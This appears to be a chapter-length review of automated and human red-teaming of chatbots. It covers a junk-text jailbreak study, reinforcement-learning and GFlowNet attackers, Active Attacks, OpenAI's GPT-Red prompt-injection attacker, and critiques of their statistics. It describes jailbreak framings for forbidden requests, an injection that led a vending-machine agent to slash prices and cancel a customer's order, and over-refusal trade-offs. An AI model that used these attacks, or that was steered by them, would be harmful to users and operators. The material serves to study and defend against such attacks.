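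An imperfect match creates another problem. Kang explains that the discriminator's score reflects how often the expert takes an action relative to the current policy, not how good the action is, so the same reply can get a very different score when the policy changes. In the Monday example, "Thank you" scored 0.25 because the machine used it three times as often as people did. If the machine had used it half as often as people, the ideal score would have been 0.67. A discriminator trained against a small film-dialogue model mostly reflects that model's output, so its scores for another chatbot would be hard to interpret. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar acknowledge that GAIL gives only a proxy for the true reward.

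The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes another weakness of GAIL: it performs poorly when experts do the same task in several different ways. Conversation is an extreme case of this variation.

Much larger models have made adversarial imitation more effective. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a language model using only the judgments of a second language model, the judge, which learned to tell reference answers from generated ones. On four-digit multiplication, training with judges of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters worked as well as training with an automatic answer checker. On a programming task, training with a judge of 32 billion parameters worked better than training with the checker after 4,000 steps.

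Bou and colleagues had considered that the judge might learn only superficial cues, such as length and formatting. They argue that a capable judge moves beyond these because the generator soon learns to match them, so they no longer help to tell the answers apart. Their evidence is strongest on tasks with short, exact answers, where style can vary little. They used the judge to improve a generator and didn't test whether it could find faults in somebody else's chatbot. Still, their results suggest that the focus on punctuation in the film study is not inevitable.

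### Junk from a question generator

The second study, *A Novel Black-Box Evaluation Method for Large Language Models* (Truong, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), did test large language models. It appeared in a Vietnam National University journal, which accepted it in March 2026. The researchers work at other institutions in Hanoi, including the Vietnam Academy of Cryptography Techniques.

They trained a SeqGAN on 808,700 questions from Quora until its generator produced junk, which they attribute to mode collapse. They hypothesise that the junk exploits a blind spot in the discriminator and that the safety mechanisms of large language models share it. If so, adding the junk to a forbidden request should help the request get past those mechanisms.

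There is little reason to expect the discriminator and a large language model to share weaknesses. The discriminator learned to tell Quora questions from generated ones, and its training did not cover harm or refusals. The generator was also trained without a large language model, so it never learned which strings worked against one.

It is also doubtful that mode collapse produced the junk. The full samples in the appendices are lists of about twenty unrelated words, including names and misspellings, with no obvious repetition, although Truong and colleagues call the output repetitive. The samples look more like random draws from the study's vocabulary of 86,383 tokens than the work of a generator that repeats a few outputs.

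The training that Truong and colleagues describe was also probably too slight to turn fluent questions into junk. They report 100 generator updates at a learning rate of 0.000005. Their optimiser, Adam, usually changes each parameter by no more than about the learning rate in one update, so all 100 updates together would have moved a typical parameter by at most about 0.0005. The generator started from a saved model whose file name suggests earlier SeqGAN training, so the questions may have degraded then, but the paper doesn't describe that stage.

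### The attack and its results

The attack used two messages in the same chat. The first put a forbidden request and some junk inside a role-play or educational framing, and the second repeated the request. Truong and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the second message. Their main algorithm sends the request alone, while some of their examples add new junk and another framing.

The researchers targeted OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Microsoft's Phi. They used only three forbidden requests, which concerned explosives, software that records keystrokes, and breaking into a Facebook account. They tried seven combinations of model and request 25 times each.

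A second copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each answer as a refusal, harmless or harmful. The success rate is the number of bypasses divided by the total number of bypasses and blocks, excluding attempts that the second copy failed to classify.

| Target model | Request | Bypasses | Blocks | Judge errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Keystrokes | 12 | 12 | 1 | 50.0% |
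| GPT-OSS-120B | Explosives | 5 | 18 | 2 | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Keystrokes | 20 | 5 | 0 | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Facebook account | 7 | 18 | 0 | 28.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Explosives | 9 | 16 | 0 | 36.0% |
| Phi | Keystrokes | 5 | 12 | 8 | 29.4% |
| Phi | Explosives | 4 | 19 | 2 | 17.4% |
| All | | 62 | 100 | 13 | 38.3% |

Three rows here differ from the published ones, whose counts don't add up to the paper's totals. The corrected counts match both those totals and the success rates Truong and colleagues give for each model elsewhere in the paper.

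The keystroke request accounts for 37 of the 62 bypasses. Without it, the success rate falls to 26%. Programs also record keystrokes for ordinary reasons, such as keyboard shortcuts and games, so a model might have helped with this request without any attack. Some of the 37 could therefore be false wins, results counted as failures of the target model when no such failure occurred. Truong and colleagues report no human check of the judge's verdicts, and when Gemini was the target, it was also the judge.

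Truong and colleagues compare their 45% average on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 73% for PAIR and 76% for TAP, two earlier methods in which a language model rewrites the request after seeing how the target responds. The earlier figures come from an older model, Gemini-Pro, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is stronger. Their test repeated seven scenarios for a total of 175 attempts, but they count these as 175 scenarios and call the test broader than PAIR's, which they say had 20. That 20 appears to be PAIR's limit on queries, which they mention earlier in the paper.

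### Whether the GAN made a difference

Unlike the random film replies, these answers came from the target models. If the judge was right about them, the models have a real weakness. The cause could be the junk, the role-play framing, the repeated request or the models' willingness to answer. Truong and colleagues report no results for the request alone, for the framing without junk, or for the framing with plain random words, so the GAN's contribution is unknown.

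A better experiment would compare four conditions using the same requests, framings and number of messages:

- the request alone
- the request in its framing
- the framed request with words drawn at random from the same vocabulary
- the framed request with the generator's junk

The difference between the last two would measure what the GAN added. Detecting a modest effect would take far more than 175 attempts. If random words succeeded 30% of the time and the generator's junk 38%, a test at the usual 5% significance level would need about 550 attempts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The attempts would also need to cover many more than three requests, since repeating the same few mostly shows how the models respond to those.

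## Language-model attackers that learn from a harm classifier

Four years before the Hanoi study, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained a question generator on a chatbot's actual replies. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, one language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier scored the answers. The classifier replaces the GAN's discriminator, but it estimates whether a reply is offensive instead of whether a machine wrote it, and it stays fixed while the question generator learns.

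### More offensive replies from fewer kinds of question

The target was a chatbot made by prompting Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind language model, with a hand-written introduction to the conversation. Gopher was also the attacker. For the judge, the team fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots.

The simplest of the four methods needed no training. Gopher generated half a million questions by continuing a list of questions to ask someone, and the chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%). The second method added five of these questions to Gopher's prompt as examples. Each question's chance of selection was proportional to e^(10r), where r is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive, so a question that scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one that scored 0.1.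 The third method fine-tuned Gopher on the questions that had drawn offensive replies.

The fourth was reinforcement learning, which started from the fine-tuned attacker and used the reward −log(1 − r). This is about 0.7 when r is 0.5, 2.3 when it is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.99, so the attacker still gained from making a clearly offensive reply more so. To stop it from settling on a single question, Perez and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

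KL = E_attacker[log p_attacker(x) − log p_start(x)].

Here x is a question. The penalty is zero while the attacker writes exactly as it did at the start, and it grows as the attacker concentrates on questions it was initially unlikely to write.

With the weakest penalty, the chatbot replied offensively more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Training had led the attacker to generate mostly questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, because these often drew offensive replies. The same chatbot had replied offensively to 3.7% of the earlier questions, so much of the increase came from repeatedly exploiting one weakness.

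The untrained attacker's questions were more useful for finding separate faults. The team looked for phrases that often appeared in offensive replies and traced one joke to 546 copies in Gopher's training text, which a developer could delete. They also replaced the classifier with simple rules. One rule found 1,709 replies that repeated 13 consecutive words from the training text. Another found phone numbers in 3,206 of 100,000 replies after the team changed the prompt. Such rules are less prone to error than judging offensiveness, but a person still has to decide whether giving out a particular number was harmful.

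*No Offense Taken* (2023), a replication with much smaller models, shows how much reinforcement learning depends on the attacker it starts with. One attacker drew offensive replies 42.05% of the time before this training and 68.91% afterward, and its questions became more alike. Another had far fewer successes to learn from and improved only from 3.71% to 4.15%.

### Rewards for variety

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, attribute this mode collapse to rewarding the attacker only for success and not for trying anything new. A stronger drift penalty makes the attacks more varied but keeps the attacker close to its starting model, which may be bad at red-teaming.

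They added a bonus for randomness and two rewards for novelty. The novelty rewards shrink as a message becomes more similar to earlier ones in wording or meaning, so repeating a successful message gradually brings a smaller reward. In their tests, this increased the variety of messages without reducing the number of successes. According to MIT's *A faster, better way to prevent an AI chatbot from giving toxic responses* (2024), the method also found 196 messages that produced toxic replies from a chatbot that people had trained to avoid such replies.

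Another approach uses a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to sample each output in proportion to a reward instead of looking for the highest one. In the version that Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) describe in *Active Attacks*, the attacker should write message x with probability

p(x) ∝ p_start(x) · e^(s(x)/β),

where s(x) is the average harm score of the target model's replies and β is 0.1. If two messages were equally likely at the start and now score 0.9 and 0.8, the first should appear only about 2.7 times as often as the second. In theory, ordinary reinforcement learning with a drift penalty has the same optimum. GFlowNet training can also reuse stored messages from earlier in the run, which helps the attacker to remember approaches that it has stopped sampling.

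GFlowNet attackers still collapsed, but less obviously. Yun and colleagues found sets of messages that scored well on a common measure of variety, the distance between sentence embeddings, even though nearly all the messages were attempts to find out where somebody lived. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to measuring variety by wording or embeddings. They sort messages into a grid of harm categories and attack styles, and train several attackers, rewarding each for filling particular cells. They report covering 27.63% more of the grid than earlier methods.

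### Active Attacks: changing the target model

Yun and colleagues left the reward alone and changed the target model. If the target learns to refuse the messages that have worked so far, those messages stop earning a reward and the attacker has to find others. The attacker's objective is

E[s(x)] − β · KL,

so it gains from harmful replies and loses by drifting away from natural text. The harm score is the probability that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, assigns to a reply being harmful. Training then goes through these steps:

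1. The attacker writes messages, the target answers, and the classifier scores the answers. The attacker learns by the GFlowNet method, and messages that score above a threshold go into a pool.
2. After 1,000 training steps, the target writes a refusal for every message in the pool, under an instruction to refuse. It then trains on these pairs so that it will refuse without the instruction.
3. The attacker goes back to its original parameters and loses its store of recent messages. The pool remains, and the next round begins.

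The full run has 5,000 steps, interspersed with four rounds of safety training. The researchers then train an attacker to imitate the messages pooled from all the rounds, and use 1,024 of its messages for a final round of safety training. Microsoft's Adversarial Turing Test had earlier used resets and pooled attacks to improve a discriminator.

The alternating training resembles a GAN because the attacker and the target each train on what the other has just learned to do. It differs in that the judge, which in a GAN learns to resist the generator, stays the same in every round. The target learns to resist instead, by copying refusals, and never trains directly on the harm score. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* describes a strict GAN in which one language model both writes examples and learns to label them real or fake, but the method is meant to improve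 the model, not to find failures.

The fixed judge's errors therefore affect the target as well as the attacker. If Llama Guard 2 misses some kind of harm, the target gets no safety training against it in any round. If the judge flags harmless answers, the target learns to refuse the questions that produce them.

### What the defence rates measure

Yun and colleagues tested four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They safety-trained each model on messages from one method, then attacked it with messages from six methods. The defence rate is the share of messages that did not produce a reply the classifier labelled harmful.

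Two of the six sets came from attackers that had only copied existing examples of harmful requests. The original targets already resisted about 98% of the requests in these two sets, so including them raises every average. The right-hand column below excludes both sets.

| Source of the safety-training messages | Average defence rate, all six sets | Four sets from attackers trained on the reward |
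|---|---|---|
| No extra safety training | 39.59% | 10.26% |
| Plain policy gradient | 81.48% | 72.71% |
| Policy gradient with novelty reward | 82.86% | 74.72% |
| GFlowNet | 91.00% | 86.68% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.71% | 99.65% |

Active Attacks did best on both measures, and its lead over the GFlowNet alone was larger without the two easy sets. With the smallest target, the extra safety training added 1 hour 18 minutes to a run of 22 hours 34 minutes, or about 6%.

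The paper's abstract gives a more dramatic figure. It reports that Active Attacks raised the success rate of attacks "from 0.07% to 31.28%", a gain of more than 400 times. These numbers are not one measure before and after an improvement. They come from opposite pairings of attacker and defended model, as the results for the smallest target show:

| Safety training of the target | GFlowNet messages that succeeded | Active Attacks messages that succeeded |
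|---|---|---|
| None added | 90.66% | 77.38% |
| On GFlowNet messages | 0.20% | **31.28%** |
| On Active Attacks messages | **0.07%** | 0.81% |

Active Attacks messages succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target that had trained on GFlowNet messages, while GFlowNet messages succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target that had trained on Active Attacks messages. The ratio between these rates is huge mainly because the second is so close to zero. If each of the three runs used 1,024 messages, 0.07% is about two successes in total, and two more would have halved the ratio. The 31.28% is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 25.52 percentage points across the runs. Averaged over all four targets, the two rates are 28.14% and 0.24%.

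The Active Attacks messages succeeded less often against the original target than the GFlowNet messages did, but they were more varied. Many of them still worked on a target that had learned to refuse the GFlowNet messages, while the GFlowNet messages rarely worked on a target that had learned to refuse the Active Attacks ones.

All of these messages came from attackers that had already finished training. Yun and colleagues do not report training a new attacker against the finished target, which would be a harder test. Their method relies on new attackers finding weaknesses that the previous round of safety training left open, so one more attacker might have found some in the finished target.

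The results for larger models have a similar limitation. The researchers used messages found by attacking the 1.5-billion-parameter target to safety-train nine other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. These models then resisted at least 97% of the test messages. But the attackers that wrote the test messages had also trained against the small target, so the experiment does not show how well a large model would resist an attacker trained to find its particular weaknesses.

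### One judge for training and testing

Yun and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 both to train the attackers and to judge whether the attacks in the main results had succeeded. In one experiment they trained the attacker with another classifier, HarmAug-Guard, to test whether the method worked with a different reward, but they did not use it as a held-out judge for the main results. The paper reports the same rate of harmful replies, 87.35% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, for this experiment and for one with Llama Guard 2. Two classifiers are unlikely to agree so exactly, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

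The target's replies stopped after 30 tokens, which is often too early to tell whether an answer will be harmful. Several published examples break off just as a list of suggestions begins. Llama Guard 2 also placed a question about the usual treatment for tetanus in its harm category for specialised advice, although the target had begun a sensible medical answer. If questions like this enter the pool, the final model will learn to refuse them.

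A model that refused everything would have a defence rate of 100%, so it matters whether the trained models still answered harmless requests. Yun and colleagues did not measure this. They did compare one model before and after safety training on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, and its scores hardly changed. On school mathematics problems, for example, its score went from 9.86% to 11.45%. The model had evidently not begun to refuse everything, but these tests contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, and those are the ones a model trained only on refusals would be most likely to refuse by mistake.

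The choice of classifier can affect the attacker as well as the score. In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) trained attackers in English and Turkish with each of two classifiers. In Turkish, the attacker trained with Llama Guard 3 succeeded more often than the one trained with Qwen3Guard, but its messages were less varied. In English, the reverse was true. Success rates from different classifiers are therefore hard to compare.

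*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) used separate scorers for training and testing. The attacker receives a goal in plain language, such as making the target produce malware or leak data. During training, a large language model writes a marking scheme for each goal, and a judge model uses it to score the target's replies. The main test used goals that the attacker had not trained on, and scored the replies with detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The trained attackers did better than the same model without this training. The improvement therefore can't come only from exploiting errors in the training judge, though the detectors may also make errors.

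### Training the attacker and target together

Perez and colleagues suggested in 2022 that researchers train the attacker and the target jointly, as in a GAN. Several teams have since done so. *MAGIC* (2026) describes Self-RedTeam, in which a single model alternates between the two roles. The model rewrites a request as an attack, answers its own attack, and learns from the output of an outside safety classifier.

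Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, used two separate models and compared their arrangement to a GAN. They update the attacker for ten steps while the target is frozen, then the target for ten steps while the attacker is frozen. The attacker writes a group of messages for the same harmful goal and learns from how each one compares with the rest:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

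If every message in the group fails equally, all the advantages are zero and the attacker learns nothing. This can easily happen at the start, because refusing a clumsy attack is easier than inventing a good one. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore trained the attacker alone first. When they skipped this stage, the final target was less safe on average. Stanford's dialogue GAN had a similar problem when its discriminator became too good for the generator to learn from.

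The target earns a reward for resisting attacks and for giving helpful answers to a separate set of harmless requests, so it would lose reward by refusing everything. GPT-4.1 scored both models during training, but other classifiers scored the tests, so the training judge's mistakes are less likely to affect these results than those of Active Attacks.

The table shows results for the same 7-billion-parameter target. AdvGame is another method that trains an attacker and a target together. WildJailbreak and XSTest include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

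| Training of the target | HarmBench attacks that succeeded | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 18.8% | 85.9% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Bullwinkel, 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
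| Bullwinkel, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

AdvGame made the target safest but also made it refuse nearly one in five harmless XSTest requests. With the larger attacker, the method of Bullwinkel and colleagues matched AdvGame on HarmBench and did much better on XSTest, but its target refused about one in nine harmless WildJailbreak requests. None of the four trained targets was best on every measure, and a defence rate alone would not have shown how often they refused harmless requests.

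When the larger attacker trained alone against GPT-4.1 and could send up to five messages in a conversation, it succeeded on about 90% of test goals. Against three models it had never trained against, it succeeded on 82–93%. Models whose developers had only removed their tendency to refuse did much worse, so an effective attacker needs more than a willingness to write harmful text.

But the attackers again settled on a few ways of framing a request. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that keep a model's choice of words more random. Neither solved the problem, because an attacker can vary its wording and keep the same strategy. The researchers suggest rewarding new strategies or training against several different targets.

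OpenAI tried the second of these on a far larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with about as much computation as the company uses for reinforcement learning on one of its main models. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, which means getting a model to follow instructions that conflict with those of its user or developer, often by planting the conflicting instructions in an email or web page that the model reads.

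In each training episode, GPT-Red receives a goal and one place where it may insert text. It tests drafts on the target, then submits a final attack. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, such as one in the wrong format, and GPT-Red earns nothing for it. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal, while the target earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its user's task. A target that stops working whenever it encounters something suspicious therefore earns less reward.

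In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. With many targets, each resistant to different attacks, it learned to test each target for that target's particular weaknesses. Attacks that an early version found against one of nine models did not always work on the other eight. Wallace and colleagues also trained the attacker against a frozen target. The attacker became good mainly at attacking that target and was more likely to collapse, which supports the idea behind Active Attacks.

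OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. In scenarios taken from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6. The model also resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. Part of this resistance may be specific to GPT-Red's attacks, since GPT-5.6 was trained on them. It did worse on some harder tests with kinds of task or attack that were not in its training, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

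In one experiment, GPT-Red attacked a deployed chatbot, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and talks to customers on Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel a different customer's order. The experiment needed no classifier because anyone could check these results by looking at the prices and orders. It is harder to verify that a reply is harmful, and Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on drawing out forbidden content and on attacks that develop over several messages.

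## Learned probes compared with human judges and human red-teamers

People can judge replies and write messages, the two jobs of a probe. Several studies have given people and a program the same job, but rarely under equal conditions, and which did better often depends on how the researchers counted successes.

### One judging task for people and a discriminator

Bruni and Fernández (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, gave crowdworkers the same task as the discriminator instead of asking which reply they preferred. The discriminator was a recurrent network trained to tell the real next line of a conversation from a random one. Its training data consisted of about 3.3 million short passages and included no chatbot output, so this was not a GAN.

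The first test used real and random lines, with 300 passages from each of three collections. People were right 67.0% of the time on Switchboard telephone calls, 67.7% on film scripts and 64.0% on film subtitles. The discriminator was right 58.3% of the time on the telephone calls, 67.7% on the scripts and 73.7% on the subtitles. It was more accurate than people only on subtitles, which made up about 98% of its training data.

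In the second test, a chatbot that the researchers had trained on subtitles wrote the false replies.

| Source of the conversations | Discriminator | People |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 56.7% | 51.7% |
| Film scripts | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| Film subtitles | 70.0% | 51.1% |

Bruni and Fernández used only 30 generated replies per collection. Their recall figures imply another 30 real ones, so the discriminator classified 34 (56.7%), 38 (63.3%) and 42 (70.0%) of the 60 replies correctly. Guessing on 60 items has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so only the 70.0% is clearly above chance, and the 63.3% is borderline. Across all three collections the discriminator was right 114 times out of 180, which would be very unlikely by luck, so it probably had some ability to tell real replies from generated ones.

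People could not tell real replies from generated ones on this task. Based on the recall figures, they accepted 72% of the real replies and 73% of the generated ones as real. They also disagreed with each other, with a Fleiss' π between 0.18 and 0.26, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The researchers had left out repeated replies and replies containing a placeholder for unknown words, because people would have recognised these at once. That made the test harder for people, but it also excluded one of the most common faults of chatbots at the time.

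### Patterns that people cannot see

Bruni and Fernández suggest that the discriminator may detect patterns "not discernible to humans". They examined its internal representations and found that it tended to accept replies whose representations were similar to that of the preceding conversation. They leave open whether detecting such patterns would help build a better chatbot.

A user who notices nothing odd in a single reply is usually unharmed by it. But some faults appear only across many replies. Hashimoto and colleagues, for example, imagined a model that always produces the same sentence. A chatbot that recommended one brand slightly too often would be just as hard to catch from a single conversation. Other differences, such as using slightly too many commas, are harmless.

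A discriminator's accuracy doesn't distinguish between these cases. The tester can call a difference a failure only after someone has identified the pattern behind it and judged that it matters.

### Early human red-teaming

Researchers used human attackers before they trained models to attack. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) tested a classifier for offensive language, not a chatbot. Crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would mark as safe. The researchers trained a new classifier on the successful messages from that round and earlier ones, then asked workers to attack again. Microsoft's Adversarial Turing Test later used much the same cycle with a model as the attacker.

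Workers could score up to five points, with two tries for each. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. In later rounds, a message also had to fool the original classifier, but this made little difference because the original rarely caught anything the newer one missed.

The workers changed their approach as the classifier improved. When they had no classifier to beat, 18.2% of their offensive messages contained a word from a list of obscenities. That share fell to 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third, while messages containing "not" became more common. Dinan and colleagues then let workers continue an existing conversation, so that a harmless-looking sentence could be offensive in context. The average score rose back to 2.89, even though the classifier had been through another round of training.

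In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers tried to draw unsafe replies from a range of chatbots. They held 5,784 conversations, most of them about 14 messages long. About 40% of all messages were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of the offensive ones. If the bots wrote half of all messages, roughly 27% of theirs were offensive.

The researchers also studied what made workers succeed. They gave workers new instructions to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of using obvious profanity. This doubled the odds that a worker would mark a bot's reply as unsafe, but the odds that other people would later agree rose by only about a fifth. Some of the increase therefore probably came from a change in how workers marked replies. Workers got better with practice, and those who chose to do the most tasks were more successful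 even after accounting for practice.

On a fixed set of 180 adversarial conversations, the researchers' base chatbot gave safe replies 55% of the time. Adding a filter trained partly on the workers' conversations raised this to 94.4%. Perez and colleagues also used the same collection as a starting point for their automated red-teaming, so their method relied on earlier human work.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) ran a larger project at Anthropic. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* describes the 38,961 attacks they collected from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. The target models had 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, so every message had two chances to succeed. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types of model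 showed no clear trend.

By their own ratings, the workers succeeded about 35% of the time. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and rated them on a five-point scale. Their agreement with each other and the original worker was only 0.32, where 1 would be complete agreement. Agreement rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to success or failure. A human success rate therefore also depends on who judges the conversations.

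### People and programs against the same targets

The largest recent comparison seems to favour automation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website with challenges such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least part of their attack on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who worked entirely by hand.

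"Automated" here mostly means that users ran scripts, which could send hundreds of variations of a message, not that they had trained an attacker. Users also chose whether to automate, and people who can write a script and keep going are probably more skilled and persistent than average. The way sessions were sorted adds to this bias, because the first step labelled any session with 10 or fewer requests as manual and any with more than 1,000 as automated. A beginner who gave up after five tries therefore counts as a failure of manual testing.

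Automation did better on 25 of the 30 challenges, so differences in difficulty can't explain the whole gap. But some challenges had only one or two automated solutions. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the company that developed Crucible.

The paper's other figures need to be read with caution because several are inconsistent. It gives median solving times of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, a ratio of 7.7, but describes manual solutions as 5.2 times as fast. For one challenge, it compares automated solutions with manual ones that took 167 minutes, although its results table records none. Its reported average of 472.5 attempts per automated session would mean about 410,000 attempts across the 868 such sessions, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset.

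*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) compared people with an automated search on the same 29 prompt-injection scenarios. The people competed online for prizes of up to $8,000. In the search, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rewrote earlier attacks using feedback from the target, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The search did not train Gemini.

| Attacker | Scenarios in which an attack succeeded |
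|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |

The search beat two of the three participants who tried every scenario and trailed the third by about two scenarios. The 100% figure is a much less equal comparison, because a scenario counted if anyone succeeded. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time. The search ran once on each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues think several runs could improve its results a lot. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. Several of the researchers worked for companies whose models were among the targets.

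OpenAI's GPT-Red is the strongest case for a trained attacker. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, removed the human-written attacks, and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human success rate with a single attack that it could not test first. GPT-Red, which could test its drafts on the target, did substantially better than people. However, OpenAI was testing its own attacker on its own model, in existing scenarios. Wallace and colleagues say the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of situations or types of attack that it would not produce.

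According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), the most capable attacker models already matched experienced human red-teamers. These results suggest that people are no longer better at finding an attack when the target and goal are already set.

### Cost, volume and repeatability

Human attacks are expensive when they require skill. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, seven experts worked a total of 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model. That is about 20 attacks an hour, $7 per attack and $52 per success. Most of Anthropic's crowdworkers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or less than $2 per conversation. A success in one project is not equivalent to a success in the other, so the figures show only how much the price depends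 on the choice of tester.

Programs can produce far more attacks than people can. Perez and colleagues generated half a million questions with one model, about 13 times the number of attacks in Anthropic's collection. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of red-teaming, describes automated methods as a cheaper alternative to human panels. That is plausible for running an existing attacker, but training one on the scale of GPT-Red is costly. None of the three direct comparisons gives the full cost of both the human and the automated methods.

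A developer can run the same learned probe against every new version of a chatbot, but human testers learn from one test to the next, and the group of testers changes. Xu and colleagues avoided this variation by replaying their 180 fixed conversations to each chatbot. However, the human messages in those conversations were written in reply to a different bot, so they don't change in response to what the new one says.

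Recorded attacks also go out of date. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition to GPT-5.6, none worked; the one apparent success was a grading error. This is good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists those attacks, but people who could study the new model might well find others. Programs are not perfectly repeatable either, and Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs of their search.

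### Variety and unforeseen harms

Trained attacker models often settle on a few successful messages, and people can do something similar. In Anthropic's project, about 50 of the 324 workers produced some 80% of the attacks. Some of them reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a given group beginning with a given letter, changing only the group and the letter. Ganguli and colleagues point out that paying workers per task encourages this. The cause resembles that of mode collapse in a model that isn't rewarded for novelty.

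Rewarding an attacker model for variety doesn't always help. When Padmakumar and colleagues tried it, some runs produced more varied attacks that also worked better on unfamiliar goals, but others collapsed and produced very poor attackers. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the distribution of attacks as well as their success rate, which would be sensible for human teams too.

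People seem to have a clearer advantage in finding kinds of harm that nobody listed in advance. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined. In some small groups of attacks, red-teamers sought advice related to animal abuse or tried to obtain misinformation in subtle ways. Reviewers also often used the label "Other" because the 20 prepared topics did not cover everything.

The crowdworkers also missed some kinds of attack. None of them tried to get the models to write malicious code, although the models' training data included Python. Anthropic's own staff found that a model would produce offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character, an approach none of the crowdworkers used. A different group of testers might have tried both. Recent projects often recruit domain experts. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists nine human red-teaming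 studies that used them, all from 2025 or 2026, whereas the crowdworker studies it names date from 2022 and 2024.

A trained attacker works towards goals that someone has given it, and it does much better on familiar ones. Padmakumar and colleagues' best attacker succeeded 85% of the time on goals similar to those in its training, compared with 34% for the same kind of model without that training. On unfamiliar goals, the rates were 29% and 21%. GPT-Red did find a new technique, an attack disguised as the target's own reasoning, though another team found it at about the same time. But a new technique for stealing data still exploits a danger that the engineers already had in mind. If a judge doesn't recognise some kind of harm, the attacker gets no reward for causing it, so training doesn't lead it to find more.

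*Capability-Based Scaling Trends* notes that human red-teamers often miss attacks that look unnatural but work very well, and that programs with access to a model's internals can find them.

### Longer conversations and realistic users

Many weaknesses appear only after several messages. In the conversations that Xu and colleagues collected, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each message, so they were about five times as high at the bot's last reply as at its first. The workers talking to the bots were trying to get unsafe replies, so the same rise may not occur in ordinary use.

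Automated systems can now conduct long attacks, as people can. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker that could use up to five messages. *FERRET* (2026) describes another automated system that builds attacks over several turns. Human reviewers judged that 27.4% of 1,000 labelled attacks had succeeded, compared with only 6% of the single-message ones. The two sets may have differed in other ways, but a tester who sends only single messages could easily underestimate the risk.

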